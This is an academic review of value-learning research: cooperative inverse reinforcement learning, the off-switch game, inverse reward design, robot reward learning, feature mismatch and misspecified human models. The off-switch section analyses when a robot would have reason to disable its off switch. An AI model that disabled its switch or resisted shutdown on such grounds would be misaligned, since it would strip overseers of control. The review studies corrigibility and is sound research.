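Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +4 to the person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average, and refusing is worth 0. The robot can also leave its off switch alone and wait for the person to decide. A rational person who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. This is 2.0 more than acting at once, which is the loss the robot expects the person to prevent. With a rational person,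 waiting is never worse than acting or refusing, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes, which weakens the result. The table shows the value of each option for the robot above and for one that is 95% sure the action is good, assuming the person chooses wrongly a fixed share of the time.

| Robot's probability of +4 | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, person always right | Wait, person wrong 10% of the time | Wait, person wrong 50% of the time |
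|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.40 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 0 | 3.80 | 3.40 | 1.78 |

The unsure robot should wait unless the person is wrong more than about 45% of the time. For the confident robot the limit is about 6%, so it has a reason to disable its off switch if the person is wrong one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where an off switch would be irresponsible.

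Their own model of error is more forgiving, because the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track the action's true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were switched off at random.

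Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then keep asking about things it could have worked out. The group found that this problem gets worse as the number of actions available to the robot increases. They also pointed out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch and learn what it needs before deciding.

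Later papers relaxed some of these assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that the robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, and finds that with a less rational human it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts a version by Garber and colleagues in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the result presumes an agent already trying to maximise the human's utility, and building such an agent is itself an open problem. I think this is the main limit on the theorem's use for safety, since an agent with some other goal has no reason to care what the human's decision reveals.

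### A written reward as evidence

Most engineers write down a reward for their robot rather than teach it through a cooperative game. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) kept this practice but changed how the robot interprets the reward. A designer usually has particular situations in mind and adjusts the reward until the robot behaves well in them, so the written reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence about anything else.

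Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w the weights the designer really wants, and φ̃ the feature totals that a robot following w̃ collects in the training world. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in training:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where a larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule turns this round to give a probability for each possible true reward:

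P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each one, so the group used approximations. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then runs ordinary IRL as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour.

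The main example is a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The designer forgets that lava exists. Because the training world has no lava, the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero both in the exponential and in Z(w), so the written reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, and the robot doesn't take a weight of zero to mean that lava is harmless.

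But uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each dirt cell scores −1, the direct route crosses four dirt cells and one of lava, and the detour crosses nine dirt cells. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell scoring −10, 0 or +10. On average the direct route scores −4 and the detour −9, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. The group therefore had the robot compare routes by their worst case over a sample of possible rewards. The direct route then scores −14, below the detour's −9, so the robot takes the detour.

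In the first experiments, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. It drove into lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. It also avoided a form of reward hacking that could occur when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings in the test. In the harder experiments, the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. Lava made up 5% of the test cells. When the designer fitted the reward directly to the raw numbers, the results were nearly as good as before. When the designer first trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

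The lava experiments come close to feature mismatch, but lava still differed from the other terrains in the raw numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the method can't be expected to work unless some reward the robot considers is close to the true one. They also noted that a robot that plans for the worst would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would help. Later work, such as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), combined the method with active learning, where the learner chooses what to ask about.

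### Corrections, questions and teaching in robotics

The CIRL group already included a roboticist, Anca Dragan, and the idea of a hidden reward proved useful on real machines. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues studied what a robot arm should do when someone pushes it. Most controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its original path as soon as the person lets go. Losey and colleagues argued that people usually push because the robot is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the reward.

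The reward in their model is θ·φ − λ‖u‖², where φ holds features such as the tilt of a cup and its height above the table, u is the force the person applies, and the last term penalises human effort. Only the person knows θ. As in CIRL, the full problem is a POMDP, which is too slow to solve while a cup is moving, so the robot quickly adjusts its estimate of θ after each push and replans the rest of the path. If someone pulls the arm closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next one.

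A single push can change several features at once, since someone who lowers the cup may also tilt it by accident. In one version, the robot updates only the feature that best matches the push, which works only if the relevant feature is on its list. In simulations, the quick method did about as well as a much fuller solution. In the group's two user studies with a seven-jointed arm, participants preferred the robot that learned. Parts of the work had appeared at robotics conferences in 2017 and 2018, and *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extended the idea to several related pushes.

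Dorsa Sadigh, working at first with Dragan, developed a second approach, in which the robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the reward is again a weighted sum of features, and the robot chooses its questions to learn the weights quickly. Asking whether a car should crash or stop teaches it nothing, because every plausible set of weights gives the same answer. Asking the person to choose between a slow pass with a wide gap and a fast one with a narrow gap helps it learn whether they care more about speed or distance.

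Computing the best question takes time, and the person has to wait. The 2018 method produces questions in batches and varies the questions within each batch so that the answers don't repeat the same information. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) addresses the problem that the most informative question may be hard for a person to answer. A longer treatment, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), reports that the same model of preferences has also worked with answers from AI models that process images and text. Comparisons like these later became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models.

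Research on teaching stayed closest to the original CIRL game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) combined CIRL with a cognitive science model in which a teacher picks informative actions and the learner interprets them knowing this. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied people who are still learning what they like. In its simulations, a robot that accounted for this could help them, but one that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than having no robot.

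Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how teaching relates to human control. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A the person's next block must go on the side, and for shape B it can go on the side or on top. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 75% sure of B. The person puts a block on the side. A robot that uses ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted A would do this every time and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so its probability for A becomes

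0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The first robot still thinks B is more likely, so it finishes B. Putting the block on top would have made it even surer of B, so nothing the person could do would have stopped it. A robot that expects to be taught concludes that a block on the side must mean A, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make that clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the first robot incorrigible, a term from the safety community. They also prove that, in a certain class of games, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution.

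These papers suggest that roboticists kept the interactive inference but mostly dropped the safety motive. Losey and colleagues wanted better task performance and more satisfied users, and when they discuss safety they mean keeping the arm from hurting people. Their review of prior work goes back to Kalman and covers Abbeel and Ng and shared control, but it leaves out CIRL, even though Dragan co-wrote both the CIRL paper and theirs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are an exception, since they name long-term safety as an aim.

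Some of these ideas predate CIRL. Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa had a robot infer a person's goal during a task in 2013, and Alan Fern and colleagues published a model of an assistant with a hidden goal in 2014. *Asking Easy Questions* cites a 2014 robotics paper on active reward learning. CIRL mainly added a human who knows that the robot is learning and acts accordingly. The physical corrections and preference queries hardly use this addition, so roboticists could well have developed both without CIRL.

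### Why deep learning mostly passed the game by

Deep-learning researchers had heard of these ideas. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a long survey of the field, summarises both CIRL and Inverse Reward Design, but a summary doesn't give researchers a method they can run on a large problem.

The first obstacle was the amount of computation needed to find a solution. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable and showed that the human and robot did better in a cooking task when the human taught and the robot knew it was being taught. The paper acknowledged that this work was still far from handling the real world. Eight years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who work in the field, still describe the general problem as intractable.

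The game also needs a model of the human, because a robot can't judge whether a question is worth asking without predicting how the person will answer. If the model is wrong, the robot's help can be worse than no help, as the assistive bandit showed. RLHF largely avoids this difficulty. People rate finished outputs and the system learns to produce outputs that rate well, so it doesn't have to predict what a person will do next, though it still relies on assumptions about how ratings reflect preferences.

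The published experiments didn't help. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier work had around ten or fewer possible rewards and took place on small grids, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. A few experiments used neural networks. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), for example, two networks learned together to collect the right kind of object, which was specified to only one of them. In a test where the other network, the assistant, also had to seek out information, the pair's average score was 4.7, of which the assistant contributed 1.9.

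Some researchers also doubted that the game captured the hard part of value learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda built around learned rewards, points out that an efficient solution might be for the user to send θ to the agent in some code, after which both would run ordinary reinforcement learning. Real people can't do this because they don't have their preferences written down as a list of numbers. The agenda nonetheless credits CIRL with important insights and treats the communication of intentions as a central challenge. At least one influential line of work on language models therefore drew on the game without adopting its mathematics.

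### Larger games and language models

Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, set out to show that assistance games, the later name for CIRL games, could work at scale. They built one in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. A person has a plan for a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help build it. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, and each block that either player places or removes scores +1 if it brings the house closer to the plan and −1 if it doesn't.

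PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. It built about 0% of the house, or 7% after the team adjusted the training. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

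Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the person's plan from acting on that prediction. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

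For the human model, the team recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight ways of imitating them. Models that only maximised the score built much faster than people do, while models that only copied people built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best models combined imitation with planning. An assistant trained with one of these helped real people build with significantly fewer actions. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks. Participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert.

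This answers much of the objection about computation, but only for goals that are easy to represent. Every plan is a list of blocks, the assistant is given the rule for scoring plans, and it was trained on houses of the same general kind. A person's wishes about how to treat a cyclist or a friend don't come in this form. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply in the game.

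In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play the same game many times while the human's preferences change. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The paper gives efficient algorithms that avoid searching through every pair and still guarantee, over many rounds, an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would get. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, a difficulty the original CIRL paper acknowledged.

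Other researchers have tried to help people without inferring a reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) is motivated by the concern that even a slightly wrong reward can make an assistant do serious harm. Its assistant instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly their ability to influence what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to a coding assistant, which might write the routine parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. In a user study, programmers preferred it to a baseline.

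Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to turn a conversation into an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, a written description of the user's task would be the hidden θ, one language model would play the user, and another would judge the outcome. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a similar system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and credited the 2016 game. Their assistant keeps a short, weighted list of things the user might mean and predicts how the user would answer a question in each case. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. In the off-switch example, knowing the person's answer raised the expected value by 2.0, so this assistant would ask if the trouble of answering counted for less than that.

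On a test of planning household tasks, the new assistant satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant often acted first when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often the more they reasoned, even though the requests were just as ambiguous.

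Several other papers also have language models work out a hidden intention through conversation. *IntentRL* (2026) does this for research assistants, and *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) covers shopping, coding and professional work. In the second, models identified the user's intended task only 22–32% of the time on average, compared with 48% for people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants on simulated users and checks whether they learned to exploit the simulator. For the assistant trained with patient users, only 1% of the hidden details in the answers came without a question about them, so it seems to have learned nearly all of them by asking.

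It's hard to tell how much these papers owe to CIRL. Both *IntentRL* and *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* describe the user's intention as the hidden part of a POMDP, and a CIRL game also becomes a POMDP once the model of the human is fixed. But POMDPs were standard tools long before 2016, and developers whose chatbot misunderstands vague requests have an obvious reason to use one. The connection is sometimes easier to trace in robotics. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, cites CIRL, AssistanceZero and the 2014 model by Fern and colleagues.

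## Feature mismatch: one problem under several names

A robot that learns what people want can still go badly wrong if it has no feature for something they care about. Three papers from 2017 and 2018 described this problem under different names: missing features, worldview mismatch and a misspecified objective space. Two came from Berkeley, and their reference lists show the problem passing from safety research into robotics. The third, by European researchers who design teaching algorithms, cites no safety work. Neural networks that learn their own features have since made the problem harder to notice but haven't removed it.

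### Teaching a learner that sees less than its teacher

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied a teacher and a learner who describe the same world differently. For example, a human driver may think about whether a pedestrian looks distracted, while the car has only distance sensors and cameras. The teacher's reward is w*·φ(s), where the weight vector w* is scaled to length 1. The learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix that Haug and colleagues call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A just deletes some features.

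If two behaviours differ only in ways that A deletes, the learner can't tell them apart. The teaching risk measures how much of the reward depends on such differences:

ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

This is the length of the part of w* that A hides. It is 0 if the learner sees everything the reward depends on and 1 if it sees none of it. In the example of the car and the cyclist, the weights on progress, speeding and close passes were 1, −1 and −10, which form a vector of length √102, or about 10.1. A car with no feature for close passes has a teaching risk of 10/10.1 = 0.99, while one with no feature for speeding has a risk of 0.10. These figures depend on the features' units, so they mean little unless the features have comparable scales.

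The paper's example is a row of five cells, with one feature per cell. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right. The weights are proportional to (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), whose squares add up to 2.5.

| What the learner sees | Hidden part of the 2.5 | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| Middle cell | 2.5 | 1 |
| Middle and last cells | 1.5 | √0.6 ≈ 0.77 |
| Middle, first and last cells | 0.5 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
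| Middle cell, and which side of it the agent is on | 0.25 | √0.1 ≈ 0.32 |
| Every cell except the middle | 0 | 0 |

A single feature that scores −1 on the two left-hand cells and +1 on the two right-hand cells helps more here than a separate feature for each end. A learner that misses only the middle cell has no risk, because the reward gives that cell zero weight.

The best policy goes right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, which earns 0.75 per step on average before scaling. Its mirror image goes left and loses 0.75 per step. Both policies visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner that sees only that cell could match the teacher's visits to it exactly and end up with either policy. The teacher can reduce the possible loss by demonstrating a worse policy, such as alternating between cells 3 and 4. The learner then earns 0.25 per step or, at worst, loses 0.25.

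Haug and colleagues also proved a general bound. Let μ_T and μ_L be the expected feature totals of the teacher's and the learner's policies. If the learner matches the teacher to within ε in its own worldview, the difference between their true rewards satisfies

|w*·(μ_T − μ_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*)·D,

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the least that A stretches any direction at right angles to those it hides. Better imitation shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If the learner sees all the features, ρ is 0 and σ is 1, so the gap is less than ε. This is essentially the guarantee that Abbeel and Ng gave in 2004 for known features.

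Since demonstrations alone can't reduce the second term, the teacher also teaches features. In each round, the teacher adds whichever available feature lowers the risk most, and the learner then imitates again. For a car, adding a feature could mean installing a sensor. On simulated grids with 100 features, this method did clearly better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature. Learners often performed well even when the risk was high, so the bound is pessimistic. The larger limitation is that the teacher has to know A, and someone with a new household robot can't easily find out what the robot is unable to represent.

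Another result in the paper suggests how a learner might notice the problem on its own. Under some technical assumptions, if the teaching risk is above zero, the best policy under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can consider. Suppose the learner in the row of cells watches the teacher start in cell 1, cross the middle, and stay in cells 4 and 5. An agent that liked the middle cell would have stayed near it, and one that disliked it would never have crossed it. Neither explanation fits, which is a sign that the learner's features are missing something.

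### A push the robot can't explain

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley asked when a robot should follow an order that looks like a mistake. Their introduction cites Bostrom on catastrophic threats to humanity and Soares on agents that obey shutdown commands. They found that a robot obeys less than it should when its reward model is missing relevant features, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant ones.

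Suppose a robot can take three actions, with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these features make the middle action better than both others, so if a person orders the middle action for a reason the features don't capture, the robot will treat the order as an error. Milli and colleagues proposed a test based on the first order. A robot that picks the weights that best fit the orders so far should nearly always obey the first one, so early disobedience suggests that a feature is missing.

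Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied the problem on a real robot arm that learns from physical corrections. In their main example, a person pushes the arm away from her body, but the arm has no feature for distance to people. The push also changes the arm's height above the table, which is one of its features, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table. Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights doesn't help, because the probabilities only compare the sets with one another, even when none of them is right.

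Their method compares the push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push. Take a simplified push in ordinary space, so that k = 3. If someone pushes down with strength 3 and sideways with strength 1, then ‖u‖² = 10. Pushing straight down would have lowered the arm equally with ‖u*‖² = 9, so β̂ = 1.5. If the sideways part has strength 4, ‖u‖² is 25 and β̂ falls to about 0.09. Someone who only wanted the arm lower would hardly have pushed like that. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it has, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and it learns less from the push when this probability is low.

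Twelve people tried the method in four cup-carrying tasks, two of which depended on a feature the robot arm lacked. In those two, the arm's path was significantly closer to the ideal one than with ordinary learning (p = 0.001). When the arm had the relevant feature, there was no detectable difference (p = 0.9991). Participants noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046) but didn't rate the arm as significantly better at the task (p = 0.348). Such a method can't achieve much more than this, because ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

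Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Twelve people guided the arm while keeping a cup away from a laptop, which the arm had a feature for. Ten of the demonstrations gave the arm high confidence in the right weights. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the arm had no feature for, its confidence was appropriately low for every set of weights.

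The test failed when the person was in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the method inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The method's confidence could also be too low. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the arm's reward favoured dropping to table height at once, so a single natural demonstration looked like a poor one. The method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

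### Teaching the missing feature

When the robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) detects a missing feature, it asks a person to teach it the feature through a new kind of input, called a feature trace. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall steadily from near 1 at the start of the trace to near 0 at the end.

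A small neural network learns the feature φ from pairs of states along the trace. The model allows for human error by setting the probability that state s ranks above state s′ to

e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Every pair of states in a trace is a training example, so one trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 comparisons. The robot then adds the learned feature to its list and estimates the feature's weight from the correction it couldn't explain earlier.

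The group compared this with deep inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL), in which a network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. On three tasks, each with one feature missing, feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data. In a further study, twelve people with technical backgrounds taught features in a simulator. Rewards built from their features still beat those that deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, the researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can work out for themselves what a robot is missing.

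Later papers changed what the person has to do. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) covers the case where someone teaches the robot every feature, one at a time, before it learns any reward. In *SIRL* (2023), Bobu, Liu and colleagues showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most alike. From the answers, the robot can learn what people notice about a movement, even if they couldn't name it as a feature, and reuse what it learns for many people and tasks.

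### Whether learned features solve the problem

Deep learning seems to offer a simpler solution. A network that takes in camera images or joint positions could compute the distance to a person on its own, so nobody would need to list features. In terms of teaching risk, the raw data leave out very little, and adding inputs can never raise the risk.

The feature-trace experiments show why this isn't enough. A full description of the arm and the objects took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network often learned accidental correlations between them. The group cut the description to 36 numbers and still had to train on positions and orientations separately. One feature, which penalised passing between two objects, was blurred when the network had 27 position inputs but sharp when it had only the nine that mattered. The extra inputs would have done no harm with unlimited data, but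 people give only a handful of demonstrations.

A flexible network can also hide a missing feature. The confidence test works because a short list of features can't explain a strange push. Bobu and colleagues warned in 2020 that with a more expressive model, some hypothesis may explain nearly any single input, and the robot will treat a missing concept as slight noise. Suppose a driver gives cyclists plenty of room, but every demonstration with a cyclist takes place on a wide street. A network could attribute the extra room to street width and then pass too close to a cyclist on a narrow street. Because street width explains all the demonstrations, only more varied data would reveal the mistake.

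In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) argued that robots should learn good intermediate representations from people before learning tasks. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over 100 papers from this point of view and proposed a measure of how well a robot's representation φ_R fits a human's φ_H:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R).

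The first term uses the best linear translation F from the robot's representation to the human's and penalises whatever F fails to recover. The second penalises larger representations, because irrelevant dimensions make accidental correlations more likely. Teaching risk has no such size penalty and depends only on the features a particular reward uses. A learner that misses only the middle cell in the row of five has a teaching risk of zero, but the two-term measure would still penalise it because another task might depend on that cell. The review concluded that a better-structured representation gives better alignment but always takes more human effort.

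Explicit features were still in use in 2026. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People keep the features they care about fairly constant, so one that varies widely may not have been demonstrated properly. The robot tells the person in ordinary language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of them. This is close to the learner Soares wanted in 2015, which would ask about gaps in its data, although the robot can ask only about features it already has. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which movements people should compare, and its reward is still a weighted sum of features.

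Language models have made it easier to add features that nobody listed. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method called FLEX. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model writes code for a laptop feature, broadens it to all electronics and removes features that no longer matter. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven navigation tests. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing one was too narrow. Twelve participants rated FLEX significantly higher than two rival methods for understanding what they meant.

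FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Designers are also least likely to have anticipated those preferences. Learned representations have mostly changed the problem from a missing feature to a feature that the data don't identify, which is easier to fix with more data but harder to detect.

### Who took the idea from whom

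The table shows which of the early papers cite three safety-motivated papers from Berkeley and the paper on worldview mismatch.

| Paper | CIRL | Inverse Reward Design | *Should Robots be Obedient?* | Haug and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haug and colleagues, 2018 | No | No | No | – |
| *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
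| *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, 2020 | No | No | No | Yes |

Haug and colleagues place their work in machine teaching, which designs lessons for learning algorithms and for people, and they also compare it with work on imitation. The 22 entries in their bibliography, one of which is the paper itself, cover machine teaching, imitation and IRL, and none is motivated by preventing harm from advanced AI. The closest is a paper on attacks that corrupt training data, which counts as safety work only if safety includes security. Haug and colleagues say in their introduction that rewards are hard to specify for tasks such as driving, but they cite nobody for this. By 2018 the point was so common that its source is impossible to trace.

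The same group's next paper, *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), moved further from safety concerns. It treated mismatched worldviews as one of several reasons a learner might not copy its teacher, along with physical limits and the learner's own preferences. One example is a robot that shows a vegetarian how to make roast chicken.

The Berkeley robotics papers did draw on safety research. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues cite *Should Robots be Obedient?* where they raise the possibility that a robot can't represent everything a person cares about. But they credit their method to a robotics paper on judging how far to trust predictions of people's movements. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the 2018 paper, the 2020 extension and the 2023 review. The review uses the terms "value alignment" and "reward hacking" and retells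 the story of the cleaning robot that dumps out its dust.

But Anca Dragan co-wrote both *Should Robots be Obedient?* and the robotics papers, so this is also a case of one research group citing its own earlier work. It shows that safety research influenced robotics at Berkeley, but it is little evidence of influence elsewhere. The 2020 extension keeps the argument that *Should Robots be Obedient?* supported but no longer cites that paper, so anyone who checked only the extension's 46 references would miss the connection.

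The worldview-mismatch paper and the first Berkeley robotics paper both appeared in October 2018, and neither cites the other, so the two groups almost certainly found the problem independently. In June 2020, a footnote in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* connected the two lines of work by crediting Haug and colleagues with a way to decide which linear feature to add. It also lists IRL papers from 2007, 2010 and 2013 that built new features automatically. IRL researchers were therefore working on missing features well before Soares wrote about value learning. Their main reason was that a robot with the wrong features imitates people badly.

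## Wrong models of human behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

A learner with every feature it needs can still get a person's goal wrong, because it also needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. If it assumes that people always choose well, it will mistake a bad habit for a preference. Safety researchers wrote about this problem from 2015 onwards. At about the same time, reinforcement-learning theorists were studying the related problem that even perfect behaviour fits many different rewards. The two groups cited each other's work. Most engineers who taught machines by demonstration avoided both problems, because they only wanted the machine to copy what people did.

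### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguished two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. The first doesn't need to be resolved, because adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an agent does. The second is more serious and arises when the learner hasn't seen the person in a situation where two possible rewards would lead to different behaviour.

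Their example is an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a cell x. It may care only about x, or it may also value a cell y that lies on the way. A learner can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the learner can also tell roughly how much y is worth compared with x. In simulated mazes of 100 cells, one cell was worth 10 points and five were worth 1 point each. With a single maze, even the best estimate was off by more than 5 points on at least one cell.

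*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extended this to a person who does many tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parallel parking, and the person also has a hidden reward that stays the same across tasks, such as for not boxing in other cars. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For example, suppose that being in a certain place is worth 0.3 to the person, on a scale from −1 to 1, and that they can either stay there or move to a place worth 0. The learner can change the task's reward for staying and use each choice the person makes to rule out half of the remaining range.

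1. The learner adds nothing to the place's reward. The person stays, so the place is worth at least 0.
2. The learner takes off 0.5. The person leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5.
3. The learner takes off 0.25. The person stays, so it is worth between 0.25 and 0.5.

After seven tasks the estimate is within 0.01, and the learner can test every place at once.

If the learner can't choose the tasks, it proposes a behaviour for each one, and the person gives a demonstration only when the proposal is clearly worse than their own behaviour. The algorithm keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the reward at the region's centre, so each mistake lets it cut the region through that point. If the reward has d unknown numbers and the tolerance is ε, the algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. Amin and colleagues proved that every algorithm must make at least on the order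 of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

These guarantees assume that the person always chooses correctly. If the person in the example leaves by mistake in the first task and makes no other errors, the learner rules out every positive value and settles on 0. More tasks increase its confidence in this wrong answer.

### A choice that fits opposite goals

People's mistakes also follow patterns. Suppose someone's route to lunch passes a doughnut shop. Eating a doughnut gives them +4 at once and −6 an hour later, while walking past gives 0. The total is −2, so they would be better off without it. But people often give too little weight to what comes later. In a common model called hyperbolic discounting, they divide the value of an outcome d hours away by 1 + d. Two hours beforehand, the doughnut seems worth 4/3 − 6/4 ≈ −0.17, so they plan to walk past. At the door it seems worth 4 − 6/2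 = +1, so they go in.

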